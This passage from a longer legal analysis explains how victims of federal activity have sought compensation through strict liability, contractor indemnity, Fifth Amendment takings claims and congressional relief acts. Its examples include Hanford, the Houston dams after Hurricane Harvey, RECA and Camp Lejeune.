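Judge Schroeder of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held the companies strictly liable under Washington law in *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (2008). Making plutonium was uncommon and carried a high risk of grave harm, and some radioactive iodine would escape however careful the operators were. She weighed those factors against the project's great value to the nation and concluded that the project was abnormally dangerous. The companies said they had not known in the 1940s what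 the iodine could do. Schroeder answered that they should have anticipated some harm of this general kind, since the project's own scientists had set limits on exposure.

The companies had three other arguments:

- **The government contractor defense.** Schroeder held that the nuclear-accident statute displaced it. One of her reasons was that *Boyle* was less than two months old when Congress amended the statute in 1988, so Congress could not have taken the defense for granted. Her better reason was that Congress had promised to cover contractors' liability so that victims would be paid. The promise would achieve little if companies could avoid liability by showing that they were contractors.
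- **Federal radiation limits.** Nuclear operators are not liable for releases within limits that federal law sets, but no such limits existed in the 1940s. The scientists' limits were internal rules without the force of law.
- **The public-duty exception.** Strict liability does not apply to someone whom the law requires to do the dangerous work, such as a railroad that must accept explosives as freight. Schroeder called this a close question but ruled against the companies because they had volunteered, however patriotic their reasons. In 1993 a federal court in Kentucky had applied that state's broader exception to a nuclear facility.

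The first ruling probably decided the outcome for General Electric. The court agreed that the contractor defense can protect a company that runs a plant to government specifications. General Electric had raised the problem of cooling times, and the government had overruled the company. Without the nuclear-accident statute, General Electric would have had a strong defense for what it released afterward. The Hanford decision may therefore be little help to people living near a dangerous non-nuclear federal plant.

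### What the Hanford residents received

Under strict liability, the residents did not have to prove fault, but they still had to prove that the iodine had caused their illnesses. Studies had firmly linked thyroid disease only to doses of at least 100 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, and none of the people whose cases went to trial had received that much. So they needed experts to argue that smaller doses could cause the same diseases.

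A jury heard six test cases in 2005. It awarded $227,508 and $317,251 to two people with thyroid cancer and could not agree about a third, who lost at a second trial. The three people with underactive thyroids also lost, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ordered new trials for them because of errors in handling expert testimony.

The Spokesman-Review's *Hanford downwinders legal battle is closing* reports that the defense had once offered $150,000 for thyroid cancer, $40,000 for an underactive thyroid and $10,000 for thyroid nodules, but only to people whose doses were high enough. Steele's *U.S. settles with some Hanford downwinders* reports that a later deal gave 139 people with underactive thyroids $5,683 each, just under $800,000 in total. By then the government had spent more than $60 million on the companies' defense. The last plaintiffs settled confidentially or dropped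 their claims in 2015.

One of the residents' lawyers complained of a "scorched-earth defense." The low offers may also reflect weak evidence, since a federal study published in 1999 found no increase in thyroid disease among people exposed as children. Either way, removing the need to prove fault does not make a radiation case quick or cheap.

### The opposite rule for weapons tests

In the nuclear testing program, however, people can sue only the United States, not the contractor, for radiation injuries caused by the contractor's part in the tests. Congress first set this limit in a 1984 law, which it replaced in 1990. The current law, the U.S. Code's *Contractor liability for injury or loss of property*, applies no matter when the contractor acted, so it also covers the tests of the 1950s.

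If a victim sues a contractor, the United States replaces the contractor as defendant, much as it replaces a federal employee under the Westfall Act. The FTCA's limits then apply, so the victim can no longer argue strict liability and has to overcome the discretionary-function exception, even if the contractor acted alone. For service members, the Feres doctrine usually bars the claim. People exposed to fallout in Nevada therefore could not sue the testing contractors, although someone who drank contaminated milk near Hanford could sue DuPont without proving fault.

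Congress had a reasonable case for making the government the defendant, since the government had designed the program and controlled the tests. But Congress did not make the government accept the liability a private contractor would have had, so the law protected the companies at the victims' expense. In *Hencely*, Thomas cited the law as evidence that Congress knows how to protect contractors when it wants to. The Congressional Research Service mentions it as an example Congress could consider if it wants to change the result of that case.

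### Who pays when the government has promised indemnity?

The Department of Energy was not a defendant in the Hanford litigation. But it had a contractual right to direct the companies' defense, according to its *Other Major Litigation of Direct Interest to DOE*, and the government had agreed to pay all verdicts and settlements. The residents thus obtained money from the Treasury on a strict-liability theory that *Nelms* would have barred if they had sued the United States.

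A federal agency needs authority from Congress to promise to cover a contractor's liability to victims. Federal law generally forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, and an open-ended promise would usually break that rule. Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute on defense contracts, allows an exception. Under its implementing executive order, the Defense Department, NASA and several other agencies can indemnify a contractor against risks that are "unusually hazardous or nuclear."

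The agency has to approve the indemnity and define the risks in the contract. The government then covers claims for death, injury and property damage from those risks beyond what the contractor's insurance covers. It can also take control of the defense. The standard terms cover ordinary negligence but exclude losses caused by willful misconduct or bad faith by the company's senior managers.

An indemnity is a promise to the contractor, so victims can't claim under it directly. They still have to win or settle a suit against the contractor, and if the suit fails under *Boyle* or *Yearsley*, the government owes nothing under the indemnity. The indemnity helps victims most after a large disaster, when their losses could exceed the contractor's assets.

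Indemnity also weakens one of the main reasons for holding companies liable, because a company that expects the Treasury to pay has less incentive to spend on safety. An agency could preserve some of that incentive by making the company bear the first part of any loss, but a company that thinks its share is too large may refuse the work, as DuPont did at first. Without an indemnity, victims go unpaid once the company's insurance and assets run out, even when the government's decisions contributed to the harm.

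## Can property owners be paid without proving fault?

Property owners can collect from the United States without proving fault if the government has taken their property. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation for a taking however careful officials were, and the FTCA's exceptions do not apply. But an owner generally has to show that the government intended to invade the property or should have expected that it would. Most accidents do not meet that test, and the Fifth Amendment does not require compensation for deaths or injuries.

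### A claim based on the Constitution

The Takings Clause, part of the Fifth Amendment, lets the government take someone's property for a public purpose only if it pays the owner "just compensation." When an agency wants land for a road, it normally files a condemnation suit and pays the market price. If the government invades property without going to court first, the owner can bring an inverse condemnation suit, asking a judge to recognize that a taking has already happened and to order payment.

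The Tucker Act of 1887 waives sovereign immunity for these suits. It covers money claims founded on the Constitution but excludes torts. Claims above $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, where a judge decides them without a jury. Appeals go to the Federal Circuit.

A takings claim is better for the owner than an FTCA claim in several ways. The owner has six years to sue, instead of two to file a claim, and does not have to go to the agency first. An owner who wins gets interest from the date of the taking and can usually recover reasonable legal fees. But the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a case while the same owner has a suit over the same events pending in another court, so an owner who begins with a tort suit may lose the takings claim.

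### Low flights over a chicken farm

The Causbys raised chickens on 2.8 acres near an airport at Greensboro, North Carolina. In May 1942 the military began using the airport. Its bombers and fighters passed 67 feet above the family's house and 18 feet above their tallest tree as they came in to land. About 150 chickens died by flying into the walls in fright, and the Causbys had to give up the business. They also had trouble sleeping.

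In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had to pay landowners for flights over their property, even though the pilots were following an approved glide path and had not been careless. Justice Douglas rejected the old doctrine that a landowner owns everything up to the heavens, because it would make every transcontinental flight a series of trespasses. But owners control the air just above their land, since otherwise they could not build or plant trees. Flights become a taking when they are "so low and so frequent" that they directly and immediately interfere with the use of the land.

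Compensation depends on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. The trial court had set compensation at $2,000, but Douglas sent the case back because the court had not specified exactly what the government had acquired. The government had acquired an easement, a right to use someone else's land for a particular purpose. The U.S. Court of Claims' *Causby v. United States* (1948) defined it as the right to fly between 83 and 365 feet above the ground.

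*Causby* would have been little help to the homeowner in *Laird v. Nelms*, because the supersonic plane flew high in the public airspace. A homeowner who heard regular booms along a fixed training route would have a better claim, but the government could still point out that Justice Douglas distinguished the Causbys from people living beside a railroad, who had received no compensation for the noise, vibration and smoke of passing trains.

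### Telling a taking from a tort

Courts now start with the test from the Federal Circuit's *Ridge Line, Inc. v. United States* (2003). The Postal Service had built a facility uphill from a West Virginia shopping center and paved much of the site. Storm runoff onto the center's land rose by at least 70 percent. The owner built a detention pond to hold the water, and the Postal Service refused to share the cost.

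The court set two conditions for treating such harm as a possible taking:

1. The government intended to invade the property, or the invasion was the "direct, natural, or probable result" of something it had authorized.
2. The invasion gave the government a benefit at the owner's expense, or at least kept the owner from enjoying the property for an extended period. An injury that merely lowers the property's value is not enough.

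For the first condition, the court cited *Columbia Basin Orchard v. US* (1955), in which the government discharged water into a lake. The discharge and unprecedented rain together contaminated a spring and killed an orchard's fruit trees. Nobody could have expected that, so the loss was at most a tort. For the second condition, the court repeated an older statement that one or two floods do not make a taking, though repeated floods often do.

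The shopping center also had to show that West Virginia law gave it a right to be free of the extra water. Under that law, the question is whether a landowner handled surface water reasonably, considering the harm to neighbors and the usefulness of the project. An owner who does not have to prove negligence may therefore still have to argue about reasonableness.

The Supreme Court loosened the rule about isolated floods in *Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States* (2012). For seven years the Army Corps of Engineers departed from its operating manual for a dam, releasing water more slowly so that farmers downstream had longer to harvest. The longer floods killed timber in a state wildlife area. The government argued that flooding is a taking only if it is permanent or sure to recur. Justice Ginsburg, writing for a unanimous Court, refused to exempt temporary floods. She told courts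 to consider:

- how long the flooding lasted
- whether the government intended it or could have foreseen it
- the character of the land
- what the owner could reasonably expect when investing in it
- how severe the interference was

She did not say how much weight each factor carries. Foreseeability is especially hard to apply because, as *Hansen v. United States* points out, some courts use it as evidence of what officials intended and others use it to decide whether the government's act caused the harm. The Federal Circuit (2023) later removed some of the uncertainty in a case about farms along the Missouri River. It treated recurring floods that the government intended or should have foreseen as a taking, with no need to weigh the factors.

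### The shipping channel at New Orleans

*Between a Rock and a Hard Place* recounts that property owners in and around New Orleans turned to takings law after their tort suit over the eroding shipping channel failed. They won at first, when a trial judge found in 2015 that the Corps had caused extra flooding during Hurricane Katrina and later storms by building, expanding, operating and failing to maintain the channel. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Memorandum Opinion and Partial Final Judgment for Just Compensation* describes this as a temporary taking. The award was about $5.5 million.

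The Federal Circuit reversed in April 2018, in *St. Bernard Parish Government v. United States*. Judge Dyk wrote that the government "cannot be liable on a takings theory for inaction," according to E&E News' *In reversal, court rules U.S. not on hook for Katrina damage*. The Corps' failure to keep the banks from washing away was therefore not a taking. Liskow's *Federal Circuit Holds U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Not Liable* explains that any remedy for such a failure would have to come from tort law, where these owners had already lost.

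The owners had also made the wrong comparison by looking only at whether the channel made the flood worse, when the government had built levees in the same area during the same period. According to Justia's *St. Bernard Parish Government v. United States* (2018), a court must also count government flood-control projects that lowered the risk. If the channel and the levees together left a neighborhood no worse off than if the government had built neither, the government has not taken anything.

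*St. Bernard Parish v. United States*, a brief from the libertarian Cato Institute, called the rule on inaction a loophole and urged the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Court declined. The objection is persuasive here because the Corps had dug the channel and kept it open to the ships whose wakes wore down the banks. It is weaker as a general rule, because if every failure to prevent damage could be a taking, the Constitution would require the government to pay for floods it had no part in causing. Causation seems a sounder reason for the result than the rule on inaction.

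### Above the Houston dams

The Corps finished two dams west of Houston, Addicks and Barker, in 1948. Their reservoirs are usually dry and fill only when heavy rain threatens the city. While planning them, the Corps considered buying all the land that the largest expected storm would flood, but decided to buy only the lower part. It recognized that it would eventually have to flood the rest to protect the city, but calculated that the interest it saved each year would exceed the probable damage.

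Developers built on the land the Corps had not bought. About 14,000 homes stood inside the reservoirs when Hurricane Harvey arrived in August 2017, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Many of the owners did not know their homes were inside a reservoir. Some subdivision plats mentioned the risk, but the trial judge thought it would take "an uncommonly attentive eye" to notice it. About 31 inches of rain fell in four days, and the water spread onto private land.

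In *Ablan v. United States* (December 2025), all three judges on the Federal Circuit panel upheld the owners' victory. Because the Corps had designed the reservoirs to hold water on this land and would hold water there again in a similar storm, it had taken a permanent flowage easement, a right to send water across someone's property. Judge Cunningham added that the owners would have won under the *Arkansas Game* factors even if the flooding had been temporary.

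Officials compared interest with expected damage in writing when they decided not to buy the land. Under the FTCA, that comparison would have been a nearly perfect defense because it shows officials making a policy judgment. In *Ablan*, a takings suit, it helped prove that the government acted knowingly. The 1928 flood-control law that defeated the suits over New Orleans's canal walls did not help the government either, because Congress cannot override the duty to pay for a taking.

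The awards so far are modest. The trial judge gave six test owners $454,535 in total, an average of about $76,000. The Federal Circuit approved payment for damaged buildings and belongings and for the easements, less any federal disaster aid the owners had received for the same losses. It struck out a landlord's lost rent and the cost of temporary housing. One owner had received $1,401 for garage repairs and nothing for the easement. The government's own expert had valued that easement at $5,000 and the owners' experts at more than $100,000, so the court ordered a new valuation.

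The Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case in April 2026. The government said in the U.S. Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2026) that it was still consulting the military about the ruling's consequences and had not decided whether to seek Supreme Court review. The Chief Justice gave it until September 4 to seek review, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *United States, Applicant v. Christina Banker, et al* (2026).

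### Below the Houston dams

Owners below the dams complained instead about the water the Corps released. The Corps closed the gates as the storm approached, then opened them around midnight on August 28 because its manual required releases once the reservoirs reached a certain height. The combined flow peaked at 13,800 cubic feet per second, and one owner came back by boat to find his refrigerator floating in the kitchen. The Corps knew that anything above about 3,000 cubic feet per second could flood homes, and it had maps showing which ones.

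A judge dismissed these claims in 2020, but the Federal Circuit revived them two years later. In April 2026, Judge Smith of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims ruled for the owners in *In re Downstream Addicks and Barker (Texas) Flood-Control Reservoirs* (2026), finding the flooding both foreseeable and intended. The ruling decided only that the government is liable. The twelve test owners claim $22 million, including $17 million for one apartment business. Casady (2026) notes in *Houston Property Owners Win Takings Case Over Hurricane Harvey Downstream Flooding* that the ruling came nearly nine years after the storm.

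The government argued that it had to release the water to keep the dams from failing, which it estimated would have put 600,000 lives at risk. But both sides agreed that the Corps had followed its ordinary operating manual, not its emergency plan, which suggests that the flooding was part of the design.

The government's better argument was that the downstream owners' homes would have taken on even more water if it had never built the dams. The judge instead compared the releases with what would have happened if the gates had stayed closed, and found that the releases made the flooding worse, according to ELR's *In re Downstream Addicks and Barker (Texas) Flood-Controlled Reservoirs* (2026). This may be the most vulnerable part of the ruling on appeal, since *St. Bernard* requires courts to count the protection that government projects provide. The owners can answer that they bought homes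 below existing dams, and that their complaint is about the separate decision to open the gates.

### What the Takings Clause leaves out

A single accident is usually a tort rather than a taking. In October 2003 a lost hunter lit a signal fire in a California national forest, and it grew into the Cedar Fire. Landowners whose property burned claimed that the government had taken it. The Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal of their claim in *Cary v. United States* (2009). The victims of the Texas City explosion would have had the same difficulty, because the government had not intended the explosion and could have argued that nobody foresaw it.

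The government must also have authorized the act that caused the damage. *Takings, Torts & Turmoil* distinguishes acts outside an official's authority, which cannot be takings, from authorized but illegal acts, which can. Under the FTCA, a victim's best argument is often that an employee broke a binding rule. As a result, takings law tends to cover harm that officials planned, and the FTCA harm from breaking the rules. An owner may have no claim under either when the damage was the unplanned result of a permitted choice.

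The Clause protects property, so it does not cover death or injury. Harvey killed 68 people, and a family that lost someone to the releases could recover for its damaged property but not for the death. Business owners cannot recover lost profits either.

Owners also go unpaid for some property the government destroys deliberately. As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army blew up the city's oil terminals to keep the enemy from using them. The government later paid the companies for their fuel and transport equipment but not for the terminals. The Supreme Court upheld that refusal 7–2 in *United States v. Caltex* (1952), reasoning that the Fifth Amendment does not require compensation for every wartime loss. Douglas, who had written *Causby*, dissented. He thought the public should pay when the government sacrifices one owner's property for the common good.

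A similar defense, necessity, applies in some peacetime emergencies, as when firefighters pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading. In *Ablan*, the Federal Circuit limited the defense to emergencies the government could not have foreseen. It did not cover the flood in that case because the government had expected such a flood since the 1940s.

### Two shops below one dam

Suppose the Corps runs a flood-control dam above a small town. The manual requires it to open the gates when the reservoir reaches a certain height, and its maps show that the water will reach the town's bakery. After a week of rain, the Corps opens the gates and the water does $100,000 of damage to the bakery. The following summer, a corroded gate breaks on a dry day and the water does $100,000 of damage to a hardware store.

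The baker has a strong takings claim. The Corps intended the release, used the bakery's land to protect the dam and will do the same after the next heavy rain. The baker can recover for the ovens, the building and the drop in the property's value, but not for business lost during the weeks without customers. The claim does not depend on whether opening the gates was the right decision. The government's best defense would be that the bakery would have flooded just as badly without the dam.

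The hardware store's owner will probably lose. The Corps neither wanted nor expected the gate to break, and one flood of this kind is not a taking. An argument that the Corps should have replaced the gate would be a complaint about inaction. A tort claim would require proof of negligence and would have to overcome the discretionary-function exception. Even if an inspector skipped a required check, the government could still invoke the 1928 flood-control law.

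So the government pays the owner it deliberately harmed, perhaps for good reasons, but not the one it harmed through neglect. If the baker and the store owner had both drowned, neither family would have a takings claim for the death.

### Does fairness call for more?

The usual argument for a wider remedy comes from *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). A shipbuilder defaulted on a Navy contract, and the government took the unfinished boats. Unpaid suppliers held liens on the boats, but the liens became worthless because nobody can enforce a lien against the United States. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the liens. It wrote that the Takings Clause keeps the government from making a few people carry burdens that "in all fairness and justice, should be borne by the public as a whole."

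That principle does not obviously depend on what officials expected. The town has the dam for its own safety, and broken gates are one of the risks of having a dam. The hardware store's owner bears the resulting loss alone, as the baker would without compensation. The principle also seems to apply more strongly to a death than to a flooded kitchen.

The reply is that such a rule would turn every accident into a constitutional claim. If a mail truck hit a parked car, the car's owner could demand just compensation even if the driver was not careless, and Congress could not set conditions on the claim as it does in the FTCA. The text supports this reply, because the Fifth Amendment applies to property that the government has "taken," whereas many state constitutions also require payment for property that a public project has damaged. The cases also differ in principle, because the Corps gets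 something it would otherwise have had to buy when it floods the bakery but gets nothing from a broken gate.

Predictions of ruinous liability deserve some skepticism. The government made one in *Arkansas Game*, and Ginsburg replied that no such disaster had followed *Causby*. Her reply is right as a reading of the Constitution, but she was rejecting a blanket exemption for temporary floods, not proposing to cover accidents.

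The case against compensation is weaker when officials know a program will damage somebody's property but cannot say whose. The government gets its benefit by accepting that damage, much as it did when it did not buy the land behind the Houston dams. An owner could argue that the harm is the "probable result" of an authorized activity, but the claim would probably fail the second part of the *Ridge Line* test if the program damaged each house only once. Congress could still pay such owners by statute, and unlike a court applying the Takings Clause, it could also pay for deaths and injuries.

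## How has Congress paid victims whom the courts turned away?

Congress has sometimes passed relief acts, which pay a defined group of people after a particular harm. Most do not require victims to prove that anyone was careless, and together they have paid billions of dollars to people who had lost in court or probably would have. But Congress decides each time whether to pay, whom to pay and how much. It acted three months after a dam failed in Idaho but took 80 years to cover people who lived near the first atomic test.

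### The Texas City act

On August 12, 1955, eight years after the explosions and two years after the victims lost in *Dalehite*, Congress accepted "compassionate responsibility" for the losses at Texas City. *Public Law 378* (1955) put the Secretary of the Army in charge of the claims. The Army could decide only whether a loss resulted from the explosions and fires, whom to pay, and how much. It had no authority to consider whether anyone had been negligent, so the victims did not have to prove their case against its officers again.

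In other ways the act was strict. It limited each claim for death, injury or property damage to $25,000, so Captain Dalehite's widow and son could get at most a third of the $75,000 the trial judge had awarded them for his death. The Army also had to subtract any insurance payment except life insurance. An insurer that pays for a loss can normally take over the customer's claim, but Congress barred the Army from reimbursing insurers. That was a sensible way to limit the cost, because insurers had charged premiums for taking this kind of risk.

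The least fair condition was that a claim had to have been part of a lawsuit filed before April 25, 1950. The Supreme Court had since held that those lawsuits could not succeed, so Congress was rewarding people for having brought them. A widow who hadn't sued because her lawyer correctly told her she would lose got nothing. The Army could excuse a late suit only for a legal reason, such as the claimant being a minor or insane.

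Congress' *Public Law 86-381* (1959) corrected part of this. It removed the lawsuit requirement for deaths and for permanent disabilities rated at 40 percent or more, but a person with a 30 percent disability who had not sued in time was still excluded. It also made each death or injury a separate claim, allowed some disabled siblings of the dead to apply, and required the Army to reopen affected claims even if the claimants had signed releases. One provision dealt with a single dissolved company and its two stockholders.

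Congress was still handling individual cases in 1974, when *Private Law 93-81* paid $12,500 to Rita Petermann Brown of New Orleans for injuries her former husband had suffered in the disaster 27 years earlier.

### What the Texas City victims received

Under the 1955 act, 1,394 people received a total of $17 million, or about $12,000 each, according to US Deadly Events' *1947 — April 16-17, Grandcamp Ammonium Nitrate Explos./Fire, Texas City, TX*. The total was less than 9 percent of the $200 million the victims had claimed in court.

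The comparison makes the act's payments look less generous than they were, because it uses the sums plaintiffs claimed. People suing under the FTCA have a reason to ask for too much, since a court usually cannot award more than the amount in their claim. Nobody tests that figure unless the case settles or goes to trial.

A better comparison is with the damage at Texas City, which US Deadly Events puts at $100 million. The payments were about a sixth of that, and some of the money was for deaths and injuries. Much of the unpaid loss probably fell on insurers, which the act excluded, and on industrial companies, for which $25,000 would have made little difference.

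### A munitions plant, a dam and two fires

On July 8, 1963, an explosion hit a government-owned munitions plant that Day and Zimmerman operated in Bowie County, Texas. Congress responded with *Public Law 89-757* (1966), which reused much of the Texas City act, including the words "compassionate responsibility" and the $25,000 limit, although prices had risen since 1955. This time Congress covered deaths and injuries but not property, and it did not require claimants to have filed a lawsuit.

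Congress was much more generous after the Teton Dam collapsed in Idaho on June 5, 1976. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency, had just built the dam and was filling its reservoir for the first time. The flood killed 11 people and wrecked several towns. In September Congress promised to compensate the victims fully, whatever had caused the collapse. The government eventually paid about $322 million on more than 7,500 claims.

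In May 2000 the National Park Service lit a planned fire to clear brush near Los Alamos, New Mexico. It escaped, became the Cerro Grande fire and left more than 400 families homeless. Congress passed a compensation act in July, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid more than $400 million.

The Forest Service made a similar mistake in New Mexico in 2022, when planned burns escaped and grew into the Hermit's Peak/Calf Canyon fire, the largest in the state's history. By the end of September, Congress had passed an act covering property damage, economic losses and injuries, with an initial $2.5 billion in funding, according to PolicyRisk's *Hermit's Peak/Calf Canyon Fire Assistance Act*. Congress later raised the total to $5.45 billion. By June 23, 2026, FEMA had paid $3.51 billion on 24,502 claims.

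FEMA has paid claims much more slowly than Congress passed the act. The agency admits missing the act's 180-day deadline for some claims, according to On Land's *Failing to Deliver*. An inspector general also warned that FEMA risked spending the money without paying every valid claim. In an April 2026 statement on Capitol Releases, the act's sponsors were still complaining of "unacceptable delays." Some delay is hard to avoid when an agency pays people for what they lost, because someone has to value each burned house and pasture.

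### Could Congress replace lawsuits with smaller benefits?

By 1980 many people had sued over fallout from the Nevada weapons tests. The government was considering a system that would end their lawsuits and pay more of them, perhaps in smaller amounts. Larry Hammond of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Replacing Federal Tort Claims Act Liability* (1980) that Congress could do this in either of two ways.

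Congress could withdraw its consent to be sued, even for lawsuits already in court. Hammond relied on *Lynch v. United States* (1934), in which the Supreme Court called such consent a privilege that Congress could take back at any time. On that reasoning, Congress did not have to offer the fallout victims anything in return. But Hammond thought it unwise to depend on *Lynch* alone. The Court had ruled for the people suing in that case, and it had never upheld a law that took away someone's existing tort claim and gave little or nothing in its place.

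The other way was to give the victims a fair exchange. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court had upheld a limit on the liability of nuclear power companies. People living near the plants received a "reasonably just substitute" for ordinary lawsuits, which included an assured fund of $560 million, and they did not have to prove fault.

Hammond thought fallout victims could receive a similar bargain, because their lawsuits faced serious obstacles. The discretionary-function exception shielded the planning of the tests from lawsuits, some people might have filed too late, and it was often very hard to show that fallout had caused a particular cancer. A claims system could instead pay people who had probably been exposed and had developed cancers associated with radiation, even if many of them could not have proved their cases in court. To afford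 this, it could leave out compensation for pain and suffering.

This is a good bargain for someone with a weak case, but someone with a strong case might have won far more at trial. The government also has a conflict of interest when it decides what claims against itself are worth. Hammond acknowledged that courts might look harder at such a law than at one that adjusts rights between private parties. He also noted that an open-ended entitlement would be easier to defend than a limited fund, which might run out.

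### The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) in 1990. It had not made the exchange in 1980, and by the time it acted, the courts had rejected the fallout suits, so most victims no longer had much of a claim to give up. The act resembles the system Hammond described. People qualify if they were in a listed place at a listed time and later developed a listed disease. The government then presumes that radiation caused the disease and pays a fixed sum. Service members who took part in the tests can also apply.

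The original payments were $50,000 for people downwind of the tests, up to $75,000 for test participants and $100,000 for uranium miners. Congress did not increase them for inflation, so they had lost more than half their value by 2025. The Justice Department's *Awards to Date* (2026) shows $2.74 billion in approved payments on 42,596 claims filed before July 2025. The department denied another 14,482. It approved 84 percent of decided claims from downwinders but 59 percent of those from test participants.

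The program stopped taking claims in June 2024. The Senate had voted to extend and expand it, but the House did not vote on the bill. People who fell ill or learned of the program over the next year could not apply. Congress revived it in July 2025 as part of a large tax and spending law. The law raised payments to downwinders and test participants to $100,000. It also covered people who had lived near radioactive waste from the Manhattan Project and, for the first time, people in New Mexico who had been downwind of the first atomic test in 1945.

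By November 17, 2026, the government had awarded more than $1 billion under the revived act, according to the Justice Department (2026). It had received over 67,000 claims and approved over 14,000. Figures from July show only five denials, but more than 80 percent of claims were still pending, so the low number probably reflects which claims officials decided first more than how many will succeed.

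Eligibility still depends partly on boundaries that Congress drew. KCUR (2025) reports that the waste provisions cover 21 ZIP codes in Missouri, along with others in Kentucky, Tennessee and Alaska. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had campaigned for the expansion. It left out Guam, where residents say fallout from the Pacific tests reached them. *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* (Obee, 2026) reports that Guam's delegate to the House, who cannot vote on the final passage of a bill, introduced a new RECA bill in August 2026. The evidence of exposure differs from place to place, but the difference in political influence very likely mattered.

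The filing deadline is December 31, 2027. Cold War Patriots (2026), an advocacy group for nuclear workers, describes the short filing period as a way to win votes from both parties and contain the cost. A short deadline saves money partly because some eligible people miss it. The group reports that only 211 uranium workers had filed new claims by mid-January 2026, far fewer than expected.

### Camp Lejeune

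From 1953 to 1987 the drinking water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine base in North Carolina, contained benzene and industrial solvents that can cause cancer. Courts dismissed the victims' FTCA suits, partly because of the discretionary-function exception and the Feres doctrine. In 2022 Congress gave them a new right to sue. The Camp Lejeune Justice Act covers anyone, including service members, who spent at least 30 days on the base in those years. They do not have to prove negligence, but they must show that the water was at least as likely as not to have caused their illness. They had two years to file a claim.

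About 408,500 people filed claims under the Camp Lejeune Justice Act. By September 2026, four years after the act passed, the government had paid $872 million to 2,822 of them, according to Roll Call's *Settlement of Camp Lejeune case shows dilemma facing many victims* (2026). That is fewer than one in a hundred claimants.

Nearly all of this money has gone through a voluntary program that pays fixed sums for nine diseases or groups of diseases. Someone with leukemia receives $150,000 after less than a year on the base, $300,000 after one to five years and $450,000 after more than five. The family receives another $100,000 if the disease was fatal. But only about 12 percent of claimants are eligible, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Speeds Up Millions in Payouts to Some Camp Lejeune Victims*, and many of those have not sent the necessary papers. According to a court filing in Camp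 Lejeune Court Info's *June 2026 Settlement Report* (2026), about 13,000 claims name a qualifying injury and include at least three supporting documents. Records of where a family lived in the 1970s, many of which the military created, can be hard to find.

Lori Freshwater's mother lived on the base in the late 1970s and early 1980s, lost two infant sons to birth defects, and died of leukemia in 2013. In September 2026 Freshwater accepted $400,000 for her mother's death. After a 20 percent legal fee, she and her brother will each get $160,000. She knew a broader settlement might pay more, but her lawyer did not expect one soon, so he was advising all his clients to take the fixed payments.

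He had reason to be doubtful. A judge estimated that trying every potential claim separately would take 1,923 years (WUNC, 2026). The first trial ended in October 2026 with no date for a ruling (Weston, 2026, *First Camp Lejeune Justice Act trial ends*). The deadline for agreeing on a general settlement framework then passed without a public announcement (Weston, 2026, *DOJ says it will not reconsider Camp Lejeune Elective Option determinations*).

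That October, President Trump had tied a settlement to the midterm elections. Sampson (2026) reports in *No money for Camp Lejeune toxic water victims unless GOP wins midterms* that he said, "If we don't win, there's no money." An election cannot cancel a right to sue that Congress has created, but the Justice Department decides what to offer, and a claimant with cancer may die before getting a judgment.

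### Accepting liability before the harm

Congress acted in advance in 1976, when health officials feared an epidemic of swine flu. The government planned to vaccinate the whole population, but insurers refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers against lawsuits, and the manufacturers would not supply the vaccine without protection. That August, Congress made the United States the only defendant in suits over the vaccine. It let people use any legal theory they could have used against the manufacturer, including strict liability.

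People who took the swine flu vaccine kept the claims they would have had against a private company, unlike people harmed by contractors in the nuclear tests.

More than 40 million people were vaccinated before the program stopped in December. The epidemic never came, but some people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. In 1978 the government announced that people with the syndrome would not have to prove negligence. They still had to prove that the vaccine had caused it, and many could not. About 4,000 people filed claims, and the government paid roughly $90 million.

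### Comparing the acts

| Event | Time to enactment | Proof of fault | Proof of cause | Limit on payment | Paid or awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City explosions, 1947 | 8 years | No | Yes | $25,000 per claim | About $17 million |
| Bowie County explosion, 1963 | 3 years | No | Yes | $25,000 per claim | Unknown |
| Teton Dam failure, 1976 | 3 months | No | Yes | None | About $322 million |
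| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Before the vaccinations | Not where strict liability applied | Yes | None | About $90 million |
| Nuclear tests and uranium work, from the 1940s | 28 years after the last US atmospheric test | No | Presumed from place, time and disease | Fixed sums, now $25,000 to $100,000 | More than $3.7 billion |
| Cerro Grande fire, 2000 | 2 months | No | Yes | None | More than $400 million |
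| Hermit's Peak/Calf Canyon fire, 2022 | Under 6 months | No | Yes | None per claim; $5.45 billion in total | $3.51 billion |
| Camp Lejeune water, 1953–1987 | 35 years after exposure ended | No | At least as likely as not | None in court; $550,000 in the voluntary program | $872 million |

Congress has moved fastest after sudden accidents with an obvious federal cause. Everyone could see that the Teton Dam had failed and whose houses it had destroyed. People exposed to radiation or contaminated water fell ill years later, in different places, with diseases that also have other causes. They waited longer partly because the science was uncertain, but also because the government knew more than they did about the exposure and had little reason to publicize what it knew.

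Congress does not always compensate victims, even when the federal government is an obvious cause of their losses. After the floodwalls failed in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina, Congress spent billions on general disaster aid but never passed an act to pay residents for the damage the Army Corps of Engineers had caused. Compensation would likely have cost much more than it did after the Teton Dam failure, and the hurricane was also a cause of the damage.

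### Are relief acts a good substitute for a right to sue?

The best argument for relief acts is that they can pay people whom a court could not. They cover deaths, which the Takings Clause does not, and service members, whom the Feres doctrine excludes. They also let Congress fit the rules to the disaster, such as by presuming the cause of a cancer when nobody can prove it. Even if the FTCA had allowed strict liability, most downwinders would have lost because they could not prove causation.

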